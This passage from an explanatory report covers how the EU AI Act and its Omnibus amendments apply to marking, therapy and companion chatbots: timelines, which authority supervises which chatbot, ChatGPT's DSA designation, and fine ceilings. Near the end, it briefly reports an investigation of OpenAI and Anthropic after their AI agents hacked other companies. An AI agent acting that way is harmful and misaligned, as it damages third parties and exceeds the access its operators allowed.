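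| High-risk chatbot | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| A marking tool sold only to private schools since 2026, with no significant change | Not until its design changes significantly |
| The same tool, with a new model in March 2028 that affects its accuracy | From March 2028 |
| A marking tool sold to state schools since 2026, with no significant change | By 2 August 2030 |
| A general chatbot that a school turns into a marking tool in 2028 | Immediately, because the high-risk system is new |
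| A therapy device released in June 2028 for private clinics, with no significant change | Not until its design changes significantly |

### Who supervises which chatbot

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the system and the model. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

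OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the AI Office supervises OpenAI as ChatGPT's provider. If a start-up builds an essay-marking tool on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the start-up. Pupils' complaints about the two products would therefore concern different authorities, even if both gave an essay the same mark for the same reason. A company that makes a companion chatbot would fall under the AI Office if it trained its own general-purpose model, but normally not if it licensed one.

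Products covered by Annex I are an exception. If OpenAI sold a separate therapy chatbot that was a medical device, national authorities would supervise it, presumably because they already know the device rules. The AI Office can also supervise a chatbot whose maker licenses the model from another company. For example, it supervises My AI because the chatbot is part of Snapchat, a very large platform, even though Snap did not develop the underlying models.

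National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise schools and clinics that merely use a company's chatbot. If a school used a high-risk version of ChatGPT without proper oversight, the national authority would deal with the school and the AI Office would deal with OpenAI. The dispute over purpose also affects which authority is responsible. On the declared-purpose view, a school that turns ChatGPT into a marking tool becomes the provider and answers to its national authority. If OpenAI is the provider under paragraph 12, the AI Office is responsible.

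A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. It can also act on complaints from the public, demand documents, inspect a company's premises in the EU and make a company's promises binding.

The AI Office may not have enough staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained its powers over models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

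ChatGPT now also has duties under the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as CCDH had wanted for large chatbots. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with its duties on systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission starts to supervise the service.

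### Fines and enforcement so far

The largest fines, for breaches of Article 5, can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaches of the disclosure rule and, once they apply, the high-risk duties. The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower.

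The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, but not for breaches of Article 5. A medium-sized companion company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €2.8 million for manipulation that Article 5 prohibits. If it grew into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would rise to €35 million. The relief would still apply if the larger company failed to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, so that fine would be at most €3 million.

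Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a state school might face a fine in one country and not in another. The Omnibus also introduced fines for suppliers that break their duties to cooperate with a new provider or to make a written agreement. This could help a start-up that needs test results from a model maker, if the duty covers those results.

The AI Office can fine companies under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, even one that the general list of fines doesn't cover, such as the rule on AI literacy. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine model makers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

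The AI Office's first formal steps concerned models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent requests to several model makers on 24 August 2026. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers that conduct. Neither step concerned tutoring, marking or companionship. For companion chatbots, the Replika case remains the most instructive European precedent, although it arose under a different law.
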